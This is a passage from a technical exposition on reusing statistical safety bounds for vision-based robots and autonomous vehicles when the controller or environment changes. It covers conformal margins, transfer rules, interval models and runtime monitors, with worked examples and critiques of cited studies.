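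Shortening the horizon is the easiest remedy to misuse. With a risk of 0.001 per step, a run of 50 steps has a bound of 0.05. If the delivery takes 1,000 steps, the vehicle needs 20 such runs, and their bounds add up to 1 again. A shorter horizon helps only if the vehicle can reach a safe state at the end of it, or if new measurements justify a fresh bound for the next run.

A stabilising controller reduces the penalty in a Wasserstein bound, but it does not directly change the 0.05 that a total variation radius adds to a collision probability. Switching to such a controller can also invalidate the data behind the bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a conformal threshold is valid only for the controller that produced the calibration runs.

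## Reusing a bound with a different controller

Engineers revise a planner far more often than they can repeat 400 test runs. Because of closed-loop distribution shift, a bound measured with the old planner applies to the new one only under further assumptions.

### Why an average over visited states stops applying

Let $e(s)$ be the detector's error rate in state $s$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of frames that the vehicle spends in that state under controller $\pi$. The average error rate is

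$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,e(s).$$

If the image depends only on the state, a new controller does not change $e(s)$ at any state, but it changes $d_\pi$ and therefore the average of $e(s)$ under $d_\pi$.

Suppose the example vehicle can pass a parked car on either side. Its detector misses the car on 2% of passes on the left and on 40% of passes on the right, where the camera faces the sun. The old planner goes left 95% of the time, so the average miss rate is 3.9%. With the same detector on the same streets, a planner that used each side equally often would have an average miss rate of 21%.

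Calibrating the detector can have the same effect even if nobody changes the planner. Suppose the engineers want an average of at most 2%, and enlarge the detector's boxes until the two rates halve to 1% and 20%. On the recorded passes the average is now 1.95%, which meets the limit. But the larger boxes close the gap on the left in many streets, so the planner goes right half the time and the average becomes 10.5%. The calibration data no longer applies, because it came from a loop with smaller boxes. The engineers could collect new data and calibrate again, but that would change the boxes, and therefore the routes, again.

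### Controllers that usually choose the same action

The simplest transfer rule compares the controllers' actions. Suppose both controllers choose actions partly at random and, given the same history of observations, their action distributions differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation. Now suppose we run both on the same street with the same sensor noise, matching their random choices as often as possible. As long as the runs agree, both controllers have the same history, so they choose the same next action with probability at least $1-\eta$. The probability that the runs separate within $T$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-\eta)^T \le T\eta$.

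The total variation distance between two distributions is never more than the probability that such matched samples differ. The distributions of whole runs are therefore at most $T\eta$ apart, and for any loss between 0 and 1,

$$R(\pi') \le R(\pi) + T\eta,$$

where $R$ is the risk, $\pi$ the old controller and $\pi'$ the new one. With $\eta$ = 0.001 and 50 steps, the rule adds 0.05. The upper limit of 0.0227 on the old planner's collision rate becomes 0.073 for the new planner on the same course, or 0.123 if the streets also shift by 0.05.

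This bound can be useless when both controllers are deterministic. In any situation they choose either the same action or different ones, so the distance between their action distributions is 0 or 1. If the new planner steers a hundredth of a degree further left in every frame, $\eta$ is 1 and the rule adds 50 to the bound on a probability. Comparing the distributions of whole runs doesn't help, because no run of one planner is exactly a run of the other. The distance is still 1, even if the vehicles' paths are nearly identical.

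The rule still works for a deterministic planner that rarely differs from the old one, such as one with an extra emergency-braking rule. Under the same conditions, both planners produce the same run until they first disagree, so the engineers can replay the old recordings to check what the new planner would have done, with no new runs. The new planner can collide only in runs where the old planner would also have collided or the two would have disagreed. If 4 of the 400 recorded runs ended in a collision and the planners disagree in another 8, the engineers count 12 runs. The exact binomial limit then gives a collision probability of at most 0.048 for the new planner, with 95% confidence.

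If both controllers add random noise, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a tighter bound. Suppose they draw the steering angle from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are 2% of that standard deviation apart. Then $\eta$ is about 0.008, and the rule adds 0.4 over 50 steps. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.0002 per step, which adds up to 0.01 over the run. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance over the whole run is then at most 0.071.

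The other transfer rules replace the comparison of actions with assumptions about the errors, the dynamics or the set of possible controllers.

| Rule | Main assumption | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | The controllers nearly always choose the same action | A small change in every frame |
| Error limit in every state | New environments resemble the calibration ones | Margins too wide for the available space |
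| Error rate for each state | The state includes every cause of error | A cause that nobody recorded |
| Similar trajectories | The loop is stable and perception is smooth | A detector whose output jumps |
| Lipschitz link | Errors change at a limited rate as the controller changes | Long runs |
| Cover of controllers | The engineers fix the set of controllers in advance | Many adjustable settings |

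### One margin for every viewpoint

Dixit and colleagues avoid the average over states altogether. For each calibration environment, they find the smallest margin that makes the detector's boxes cover the obstacles from every robot position. Let $A_i$ be the space that the obstacles in environment $i$ occupy, and let $B_{i,s} + q$ be the detector's boxes from state $s$ after adding $q$ on every side. The score of the environment is

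$$U_i = \min\{q : A_i \subseteq B_{i,s} + q \ \text{ for every state } s\}.$$

One bad view is enough to give an environment a high score. Because each environment has only one score, conformal prediction can rank environments instead of images. Dixit and colleagues used 400 environments, a permitted failure rate of 0.15, and a 99% confidence level for the calibration set. The margin is then the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 341st.

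If a new environment's score is no higher than the margin, the enlarged boxes cover the obstacles wherever the robot goes. This doesn't depend on the controller, so it remains true when the controller changes. A planner that collides only when an obstacle is missed therefore has a collision probability of at most 0.15.

Such wide boxes could block the robot's way, so the robot also combines its observations over time. It treats a place as occupied only if every set of boxes so far has covered it. This is safe if every set covers the obstacles, because the overlap then covers them too. But a single miss permanently removes part of an obstacle from the map. The boxes must therefore cover the obstacles from every position, which a low average miss rate can't ensure.

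The calibration environments were simulated rooms 8 metres square, with one to five chairs from a library of professional furniture designs. The detector was a pre-trained network that finds objects in three-dimensional data. The study's method and the baseline both enlarge every box by a constant margin, and they differ only in the rule that sets it. The baseline averages misses over positions as well as rooms. The study's account of the physical trials gives margins of 0.73 metres for its method and 0.02 metres for the baseline, while an appendix gives 0.75 and 0.05.

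With the wider margin, the robot never collided in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached the goal slightly less often than the baselines did. The planner chooses intermediate goals using a weighted sum of the cost of reaching them and the distance that would remain. Dixit and colleagues then multiplied the weight on the remaining distance by ten without recalibrating. The last column measures how far the states the robot visited departed from those used in calibration, as a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

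| Margin | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a missed obstacle | Runs with a collision | Shift in states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.09 |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% | 2.72 |
| Every position | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Every position | 10 | 2% | 0% | 2.04 |

Dixit and colleagues conclude that a larger shift leads to more missed obstacles and that the baseline's collision rate worsens. The table supports only part of this. The baseline's misses rose by 10 percentage points, which could be chance in 100 rooms, while its collisions fell from 14% to 2%. Perhaps the more direct routes happened to pass fewer of the chairs that the baseline had missed. A better comparison is between the baseline with the original planner and the wider margin with the changed planner. Their shifts are almost equal, at 2.09 and 2.04, but 54% of the baseline's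 runs contained a miss, compared with 2% of the runs with the wider margin.

Adapting the detector to the rooms reduces the margin but takes environments that the engineers could have used for calibration. Dixit and colleagues tried three ways of splitting about 400 environments between adaptation and calibration.

| Environments for adapting the detector | Environments for calibration | Margin | Runs that reached the goal |
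|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

None of these runs ended in a collision. With only 100 calibration environments, the 99% confidence requirement sets the margin at the 94th smallest of the 100 scores, so a few difficult environments determine it.

The physical trials used a four-legged robot in 30 layouts of four to eight chairs, and each method ran once in each layout. None of the test chairs had appeared in training or calibration, and some layouts forced the robot through gaps about 1.8 metres wide. With the wider margin, 27 of the 30 runs were safe, and the successful runs were about as long as the baseline's. The baseline missed part of an obstacle in every run and hit a chair in half of them.

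Three failures in 30 physical trials are consistent with the guaranteed safety rate of 85%, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 24%. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover these trials, because calibration used simulated rooms with fewer chairs. The trials are better evidence that the margin tolerates this change in environment than that the failure rate is below 15%.

The formula covers every state, but Dixit and colleagues checked only 2,000 sampled robot configurations in each room, the same ones the planner used to build its paths. Spread evenly, these would be about 18 centimetres apart, ignoring differences in direction and speed. A walking robot also sees the chairs from points in between, and extending the guarantee to those points would require a slope bound, as it does whenever tested states are used to cover the untested states around them.

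The other conditions are that obstacles stay still and that the planner has the robot's position, allows for its limited ability to stop, and keeps it out of unseen areas. The last of these is needed because the scores cover only visible obstacles. Sensor noise needn't be independent between positions, since each environment in the theory can include a fixed error for each position. Noise that changes while the robot stands still would require adding time to the state.

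### Error rates for each state

The worst view of a room can be much worse than the views a particular planner relies on. Engineers who know the error rate for each state can instead weight the rates by how often the new planner's routes visit each state. In the example with the sun, the calibrated detector's two error rates average at most 20% for any planner. The interval models of a detector described earlier use the same idea, so engineers can keep the intervals and repeat the calculation for a new controller.

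How precisely the engineers know each miss rate depends on how often the old planner went that way. It went right on only 20 of 400 passes (5%). If the detector missed the car on 4 of those 20, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for going right is 0.40. A new planner that always goes right therefore gets a bound of 0.40, even though the other 380 recorded passes went well.

More data of the same kind will not help if the recorded state omits a cause of errors. Suppose the engineers record only the distance to an obstacle, and the old planner approaches closely only in good light. The detector misses 2% of nearby obstacles in good light and 30% in poor light, but the miss rate measured from the recordings is 2%. If a new planner approaches closely in any light, and the light is poor half the time, the miss rate at the same distance is 16%. The engineers can avoid this error by recording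 the light level and testing close approaches in poor light. They can also have the test vehicle choose its distance at random, so that it no longer depends on the light.

### Trajectories that stay close together

Comparing actions gives no useful bound if the new planner steers slightly differently in every frame, but the vehicle's path may hardly change. If the vehicle's positions under the old and new planners are never more than $\Delta$ apart on the same street with the same noise, the smallest gaps to an obstacle also differ by at most $\Delta$. Every collision with the new planner then corresponds to an old run whose smallest gap was at most $\Delta$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 20 centimetres, and the 400 old runs include 4 collisions and 10 other runs with a gap of at most 20 centimetres. The engineers then count 14 runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.054 on the new planner's collision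 probability.

The earlier sensitivity bound for perception errors also gives $\Delta$ if the change of planner takes the place of the error. If that change moves the next state by at most 2 centimetres and the old loop multiplies deviations by 0.9 at each step, the two runs never separate by more than 20 centimetres. If the loop multiplies them by 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is about 23 metres. This factor now includes the detector, because a vehicle in a slightly different place captures a slightly different image. If the detector's output jumps, there is no finite factor.

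*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for a change of noise or sensor. If matched trajectories differ by at most $\Delta$, the risk of losing clearance rises by at most $\Delta$. This holds for any risk measure, such as the average or conditional value at risk, that never falls when every outcome gets worse and rises by exactly $\Delta$ when every outcome gets worse by $\Delta$. Multiplying the slopes of the dynamics, the sensor and the controller gives a $\Delta$ that grows with time. $\Delta$ doesn't depend on time if the loop is incrementally input-to-state stable, meaning that matched trajectories stay close whenever their disturbances are close. Every stable linear system has this property.

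The experiments show how loose the bound can be when the trajectories separate. Each of six neural networks steered a simulated model racing car around a corner, using distances from a laser scanner. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues compared three models of the scanner: one with small random errors, one that lost five of its 21 beams for the whole run, and one that a neural network learned from real scans. For each pair of steering network and scanner model, they simulated 50,000 runs and estimated the average shortfall in wall clearance over the worst tenth of them. A negative value means that the car's clearance in those runs was, on average, more than required.

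All six networks were safe with the scanner model used in training and unsafe with the other two. Their safety ranking also changed with the learned scanner, as the safest network in training fell to fifth and the fifth became the safest.

To test the bound, they paired 5,000 runs that had lost beams with runs that used the learned scanner. The largest separation was between 2.6 and 2.9 metres for each network. For the best network, adding this separation to the shortfall with lost beams gives a bound of 2.89 metres, while the estimated shortfall with the learned scanner was 0.10 metres. Replacing the largest separation with the average over the worst tenth lowers the bound to 1.63 metres, which is still about 16 times the estimate. However, these tighter bounds did correctly identify the two best networks.

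In a second experiment, four controllers for an underwater vehicle ranked in the same order in a simple model and in a detailed simulator. Neither experiment transfers a bound between controllers, because each compares a network with itself under different conditions. But the same arithmetic applies to a change of controller, and a $\Delta$ of nearly 3 metres would be too large to be useful for a new planner, as it was for a new scanner.

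### Changing the margin and the controller together

Sometimes the controller depends on a margin for errors in its model of the vehicle. Engineers set a new margin from the errors they measure in test runs, and this changes how the controller drives. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example where one such update makes a safe system unsafe.

A state $x$ starts between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above 0. The learned model predicts that an action $u$ changes $x$ at the rate $u$, but the true rate is $-(1+x)u$, so the model has the sign wrong. During calibration the controller applies $u = -0.3$ for two seconds. The state rises and every run is safe. The model error stays below 1.34 throughout 90% of the runs, so the engineers adopt 1.34 as the margin. To be safe according to the model, the new controller has to push $x$ upwards more strongly,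 so it applies a positive action. The real state then falls, and every run leaves the safe region within two seconds. The model error also exceeds 1.34 in every run, because it grows with the size of the action.

The remedy is to limit how much the error can grow when the margin changes. Suppose that, from the same starting state, changing the margin from $r$ to $r'$ changes the largest model error in a run by at most $\kappa|r' - r|$. If the controller with margin $r$ has a conformal error limit of $q$, the new margin is large enough when

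$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|.$$

For $r$ = 1, $q$ = 0.8 and $\kappa$ = 0.3, the smallest new margin that satisfies the inequality is about 0.85. The measured errors alone would give 0.8, and the extra 0.05 allows for the change in driving. If $q$ were 1.2, the smallest new margin would be about 1.29. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more and the measured errors exceed the current margin, no new margin satisfies the inequality. Once the engineers have a new margin, they drive with it, collect new runs and repeat the calculation. The margin settles near the value that equals the error limit resulting from its use, and the proof requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3.

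In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the experiment used $\kappa$ = 0.3, 200 calibration runs per round and a target of 90%. The margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 in roughly two rounds, and the model error stayed within it in 99.8% of runs. The figure was only 87.2% for adopting each new error limit without an allowance, and 66.8% for keeping the limit from the first round. No run with any of the three methods hit an obstacle, so the experiment supports the error limit but doesn't show an improvement in safety. In a separate pendulum experiment, calibrating once worked well.

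The method's weak point is $\kappa$. The proof derives it from the slopes of the dynamics and the controller, which gives a value that grows exponentially with the length of the run. Engineers can estimate $\kappa$ from data instead, but samples alone can't give an upper bound on a slope. The method also addresses errors in a dynamics model, so to apply it to a camera, engineers would need a limit on how fast the largest perception error in a run changes with the controller. Such a limit may not exist for a detector whose output jumps.

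### A radius that depends on the controller

Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*, include the cost of changing the controller in the radius of a Wasserstein ball. They consider linear systems whose dynamics the engineers know only approximately. A matrix $\Phi$ describes how the loop turns disturbances into states and actions, and the method chooses $\Phi$ directly and derives the controller from it. The engineers reconstruct the disturbances $\hat w^i$ from $N$ recorded runs and use $\Phi$ to predict what those disturbances would do under the new controller. The ball surrounds these predictions, and its radius is

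$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left\|\Phi\hat w^i - y^i\right\| + \frac{\kappa_N}{1-\gamma}\,\|\Phi Z\|.$$

Here $y^i$ contains the recorded states and actions of run $i$, $\kappa_N$ allows for the limited number of runs, and $\|\Phi Z\|$ is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance. The number $\gamma$ must be less than 1 but greater than the model error times this amplification, which is another small-gain condition.

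The first term measures how far the new controller's predicted runs are from the recorded ones. If the controller is unchanged, the term is 0 even if the model is wrong, because the recordings already contain that controller's runs. For example, if $\gamma$ = 0.2, $\kappa_N$ = 0.005 and the amplification is 5, the radius is 0.031 for the old controller and 0.131 for one whose predicted runs differ from the recorded ones by 0.4 on average. If the model were exact, $\gamma$ could be 0, and changing the controller would affect the radius only through the amplification. The Lipschitz link for conformal margins does not benefit from an exact model in this way, because its allowance depends only on the change of margin.

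The numerical example uses 20 recorded runs of 10 steps and a slightly wrong model. Micheli and colleagues repeated the test with 50 random model errors and 100 new runs for each. A controller that assumed the predictions were correct consistently violated its safety constraint, while the robust one always satisfied it, and its actual cost was lower than predicted.

The guarantee doesn't cover this example, because $\kappa_N$ is set to 0.005, with the advice to tune it in practice. Each run contains 20 random numbers, and with only 20 runs, a ball that contains the true distribution would need a value more than a hundred times as large. The theorem also requires the controller to measure the full state exactly, so it accounts for closed-loop shift caused by a wrong model of the dynamics but not for shift in a camera's errors.

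### One bound for many controllers

Instead of transferring a bound from one controller to the next, engineers can state in advance which controllers they might use and prove a bound for all of them at once. With $m$ controllers, they allow each an error probability of $\delta/m$, so Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n$ = 400 and 95% confidence, the margin rises from about 0.061 for one controller to 0.111 for 1,000. The exact limit for a controller with four collisions rises from 0.0227 to 0.046. The number of controllers appears only inside a logarithm, so the margin grows slowly as more are considered.

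Here the engineers reuse the streets but not the runs. If they have recorded 400 streets in enough detail to simulate them, they can run each revised planner on the same 400 and apply the larger margin. They need to simulate only the planners that interest them, but the margin has to allow for every planner they might have picked. The simulator must also produce realistic images from places the recording vehicle never went, which is where closed-loop shift can return.

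A planner with adjustable settings belongs to an infinite set, which a cover approximates with a finite one. Suppose each of three settings lies between 0 and 1. Ten values per setting, spaced 0.1 apart, form a grid of 1,000 planners, and every possible planner is within 0.05 of one of them in each setting. If the loss on any street changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the settings, the engineers add 0.05 to the margin of 0.111 and get 0.161 for every planner in the set. With 20 settings the grid has $10^{20}$ points, but the total is only about 0.30. If the controller is chosen at random, a PAC-Bayes bound can be used instead, without a grid.

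Justifying the smoothness assumption is the hard part, as it is with covers of states. The 0-or-1 collision loss violates the assumption, and the sloped loss can too if the planner passes an obstacle on the left at one setting and on the right at the next. For such a planner, the engineers can restrict themselves to the 1,000 settings on the grid, which removes the need for smoothness and reduces the margin to 0.111.

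### Other road users who react

Replaying a recorded street scene with a new planner assumes that the planner would not have changed the scene. This holds for parked cars but not for a pedestrian who steps back from an approaching vehicle, because his position depends on how the vehicle drives. The distribution of the environment then changes with the controller, even if the detector works perfectly.

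The comparison of actions is less affected than the other rules when people react to the robot. A pedestrian who sees the same movements behaves in the same way, so the old and new runs still agree until the planners choose different actions. The margin for every viewpoint requires a fixed set of obstacles for each environment, which does not exist if people move in response to the robot. The rule based on similar trajectories requires that small changes in the robot's movement cause only small changes in how people react. If a difference of a few centimetres determines whether someone crosses or waits, two similar runs can diverge widely.

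The iterative conformal method builds on an approach that Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues developed in 2025 for planning among agents that respond to the robot. That approach also changes the planner in rounds, with new data collected after each. This suits reacting agents because each round measures their response to the planner in use, so the allowance has to cover only the next change. But the approach still needs a limit on how strongly the agents respond, and people's responses are less predictable than those of machines.

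People may also respond to the software's reputation, not just to the vehicle in front of them. If pedestrians learn over several months that these vehicles always yield, more of them may step into the road. The old recordings would then be out of date even for the old planner, and none of these rules would detect the change.

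## Checking the assumptions in a new environment and during operation

Engineers have to check a bound's assumptions in the new district before they rely on it, and keep checking while the vehicle drives. The bound can stop being true even if the vehicle does not change, for instance when pedestrians learn that the vehicle always yields.

### Designing a test that could refute the bound

The engineers should hold out whole streets for the test rather than individual frames. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so splitting one street's frames between calibration and test data means testing the detector on obstacles from the calibration set. Runs on the same street also resemble one another. If each street has $m$ runs whose losses have a correlation of $r$, the average over $n$ runs is about as precise as an average over $n/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent runs. With 20 runs on each of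 20 streets and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 runs give about the same precision as 38 independent runs. One run on each of 400 streets would give the precision of 400 independent runs.

For each run, operators should record both whether the detector missed an obstacle and whether the vehicle collided. If the bound assumes that collisions happen only after a miss, a single collision without a miss refutes that assumption. If misses exceed the stated rate but collisions don't, something the bound doesn't account for, such as light traffic, is keeping the vehicle safe, and it may not last.

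Driving the held-out streets with two planners tests whether the bound transfers. If the detector's error rate depends only on the recorded state, the rate in each state should be the same under both planners. Suppose the detector misses 4 of 200 nearby obstacles with the old planner and 32 of 200 with the new one. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the recorded state probably omits a cause of errors, such as the light level.

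The engineers can also compare the observed shift with the stated radius. A total variation radius limits how much the probability of any event can change. Suppose it rained in 10% of runs on the test course and in 30 of the first 100 runs in the district. The 95% lower limit on the district's rate of rain is about 22%, so the distance is at least 0.12 and a radius of 0.05 is too small. The same data are consistent with a density ratio bound of 3. This comparison can't confirm a radius, because two environments may match in every recorded feature and differ in one that nobody recorded.

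### What failure-free runs can show

A vehicle with a collision rate of $q$ completes $n$ independent runs without a collision with probability $(1-q)^n$. To support a rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence, the engineers need enough clean runs to make this probability at most 0.05 at $q = 0.001$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

If one run ends in a collision, the test requires about 4,740 runs in total. Thirty runs without a collision are weak evidence, because a vehicle that collides in 1% of runs would achieve this 74% of the time.

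To pass such a test reliably, a vehicle has to be much safer than the claim requires. A vehicle with a true collision rate of 0.0005 per run, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a collision. At a true rate of 0.0001, the chance is 74%.

A bound is also hard to refute by driving. The invented vehicle's bound is 0.073, so 400 runs in the new district would contradict it at the 5% level only if 39 or more ended in a collision. A true collision rate of 0.08 would usually go unnoticed. Since the runs come from one district, they test only one distribution in the ambiguity set. To test the whole set, the engineers should choose the districts they expect to be worst.

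### Validating an interval model in a new environment

Few companies can afford thousands of runs in every new district. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead reuse an interval model of the loop and check whether the new environment's error rates fit it. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the true states and the perception system's estimates into cells. In each state cell, count how often each estimate occurs and compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for these rates, with an error probability of $\alpha$. Add the known controller and dynamics to get an interval Markov decision process.
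2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that the intervals allow. Call it $1-\beta$.
3. Collect estimates in the new environment, where the true states must be known, and compute the probability $1-\gamma$ that its error rates lie inside the intervals.

The third step uses Bayesian updating in each state cell. It starts with all sets of error rates equally likely and updates on the observed counts, which gives a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts plus one. It then draws many sets of rates from this distribution and records the share that falls inside the intervals.

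Suppose a detector only hits or misses, and the model allows miss rates from 0.05 to 0.20. Before any new data, the probability that the miss rate in the new environment lies in this range is 0.15. This probability would be about 0.98 after 10 misses in 100 frames, or about 0.10 after 25.

If every error rate in the new environment lies inside its interval, the loop meets the requirement there with probability at least $1-\beta$. The loop achieves this success rate with posterior probability $1-\gamma$. With $1-\beta = 0.95$ and $1-\gamma = 0.90$, the next run meets the requirement with probability at least 0.855. The guarantee for the new environment doesn't involve $\alpha$ directly, because it doesn't matter whether the intervals were right for the old one. But a smaller $\alpha$ widens the intervals, which makes the new error rates more likely to lie inside them and lowers the guaranteed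 success rate.

The weak point is the step from confidence in single states to confidence in the whole system. Peper and colleagues propose the smallest confidence over all states as the conservative choice, but use the median in their experiments because a few states with little data can make the smallest value very low. The theorem requires the probability that all the states fit at once, and neither figure gives this. Because the method updates each state separately, this probability is the product of the separate confidences. With 576 states and a confidence of 0.99 in each, it is about 0.003. The median also does not reflect how badly the worse half of the states fit, and these could be the states just in front of an obstacle.

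The first step has a similar problem, because the printed algorithm divides $\alpha$ among the estimates within each state but not across states. With 576 states and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the intervals could be wrong in about 29 states on average, which weakens the guarantee for the old environment. Like the earlier interval models, this one doesn't cover errors with a lasting cause.

### The two case studies

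In the first case study, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a target in a square 12 units wide, without hitting two of the walls. The agent knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. With 576 cells and 200 estimates in each, the model guaranteed a success probability of 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a starting point near the target.

Peper and colleagues then added a constant offset to the estimates and ran the agent 1,000 times in each environment. For this comparison, the model's guaranteed lower bound on the success rate was 0.58.

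| Offset in the estimates | Successful runs | Median confidence that the environment fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The median separates the two groups perfectly, but every shifted environment in the comparison cut the success rate to about half or less. The study excluded offsets between 0 and 2.45 because the success rates there were not clearly inconsistent with the model. The result therefore doesn't show how the check behaves near the boundary, where engineers would need it most.

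In the unshifted environment, the 1,000 successful runs support a success rate of at least 0.9947 at 99% confidence, far above the model's 0.58. Direct testing therefore gives stronger evidence for one fixed controller, but only the model can be carried over to a new controller.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the grid. In a separate comparison, shrinking the cells from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed success rate from 0.067 to 0.695, while the median confidence fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

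The second case study uses a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a neural network that estimates its position from noisy images. The model gave a guaranteed probability of 0.9991 that the car would reach the goal at position 0.45 when it started at position 0.2 with its top speed of 0.07. That start is only about four steps from the goal. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly, because a coarse grid makes the model too conservative and a fine one makes it too large.

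### Predicting a failure before it happens

A check before deployment can't cover later changes, so the vehicle also needs monitoring during operation. An earlier conformal monitor by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues predicts the rest of a run and subtracts a margin from the predicted safety score. Their *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends it to groups of machines and to requirements about how the machines are connected.

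The simulated drones fly among 14 obstacles. One drone must avoid the ground and the obstacles, reach the goal, and stay in contact, directly or through other drones, with a drone that flies below 50 metres. At step 50 of 120, the monitor predicts the remaining steps and computes a lower limit on the flight's score. The drones had a reference speed of 6 during calibration and 5.9 in the test.

For a simpler requirement on one drone, this slowdown of under 2% shifted the error distribution by an estimated 0.172 in total variation. With a permitted failure rate of 0.2 and 500 calibration flights, accounting for that shift raises the margin from the 401st to the 487th smallest error. A slightly larger slowdown could have pushed the shift past 0.2, where the margin becomes infinite.

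In 50 repetitions of this test, coverage with the corrected margin was centred above the intended 80%. Another experiment compared three prediction networks on the same 100 test flights with a 70% target, and their coverage was 78%, 69% and 87%. The one-point shortfall is well within chance variation for 100 flights. The least accurate network needed the widest margin, so its limits were often far below the true scores.

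The direct method took 0.05 to 0.09 seconds per flight for 5 to 10 drones, not counting prediction time. A variant that limits the error in every predicted position, which helps explain an alarm, took 3 to 8 seconds and would be too slow for many vehicles.

As with the earlier monitor, the guarantee holds only if the shift stays within the radius. Zhao and colleagues again estimated the radius from shifted runs, and describe this as a step for validating the method. The runs were the same 500 flights from which they took the test flights. The monitor can warn that a flight will fail, but it cannot detect that the radius is too small.

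### Checking the radius run by run

After each run, the engineers know its true score and can count how often scores fall below the monitor's limit. But if they apply an ordinary 5% test after every run and stop at the first bad result, they will eventually get a false alarm. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which concerns revising a system's requirements, points to confidence sequences as the remedy, which are intervals that hold at all times simultaneously.

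A betting score can check during operation, with simple arithmetic, whether the failure rate stays within its limit. Suppose a run counts as a failure when its true score falls below the required limit, and at most 10% of runs should fail. The betting score starts at 1, doubles after each failure, and is multiplied by 8/9 after each success. If the failure rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the betting score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the engineers watch. If the failure rate is 20%, the betting score reaches 20 after about 70 runs on average.

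This requires the failure probability to be at most 10% in every run, given all the earlier runs. Because conformal coverage varies between calibration sets, the engineers should allow some slack, for example by testing against 12% instead of 10%.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies this kind of test to barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that bounds the risk of reaching an unsafe state, provided its expected value changes as required. The monitor raises an alarm when the observed motion contradicts this requirement. The theorem behind such tests limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a small violation quickly. The test also needs the true outcome, which may be unavailable if the vehicle's only source is the camera being checked.

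### Widening the margin for unfamiliar inputs

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) describes a safety filter that reacts to unfamiliar inputs without access to the true state. It uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero or more in safe states. The filter permits only actions that keep $h$ from falling too quickly as it approaches zero. If perception errors never exceed a known size, the filter can subtract an allowance for them and the vehicle provably stays safe. ATOM-CBF replaces the known size with a margin that depends on the current sensor reading $y$.

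A separate module gives each reading an uncertainty score $U(y)$. For each quantity the network estimates, the method finds the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score in the calibration data. The margin for a new reading is this ratio times the reading's uncertainty score. In the racing-car experiment, the ratio for distance was 0.0369 and the average score on familiar readings was 4.28, which gives a margin of about 0.16 metres. Unfamiliar readings scored about 2.5 times as high, so their margin was about 0.39 metres.

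The study compared two ways to compute the score. The first, a deep ensemble, trains five networks from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs disagree. The second, SCOD, uses one network and estimates how weakly the training data constrain its output for the new input.

The network for the simulated racing car learned to locate circular obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 metres from laser scans. The test had 1,000 runs per filter and used square, triangular and star-shaped obstacles with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres.

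| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided | Time steps with true distance inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| ATOM-CBF with deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

The ensemble was better at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but its scores rose so sharply that the car usually got stuck. In a second experiment, a four-legged robot's network trained on clear images of a sphere, and the robot then faced a cube in washed-out images. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs when using the filter without a margin, and never when using either version of ATOM-CBF.

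These results are strong, but Yun and Azizan acknowledge that they are empirical. The barrier proof requires the margin to contain the error at every step, and with SCOD it contained the distance error in only a fifth of the steps, so the proof can't explain the 1,000 runs without a collision. Perhaps the filter's other precautions helped, such as treating each obstacle as the smallest circle that encloses it. The filter can also relax its own safety condition, at a penalty, when no action satisfies it.

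The calibration also has a weakness, because before computing the ratio it discards readings whose uncertainty score is more than one standard deviation from the average. This removes cases in which the network was confident but wrong, the errors that an uncertainty score can't reveal. Keeping nearly all the readings more than doubled the distance ratio and reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 96.1% to 28.3%. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration doesn't turn an empirical threshold into a formal guarantee.

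### What a reviewer should find

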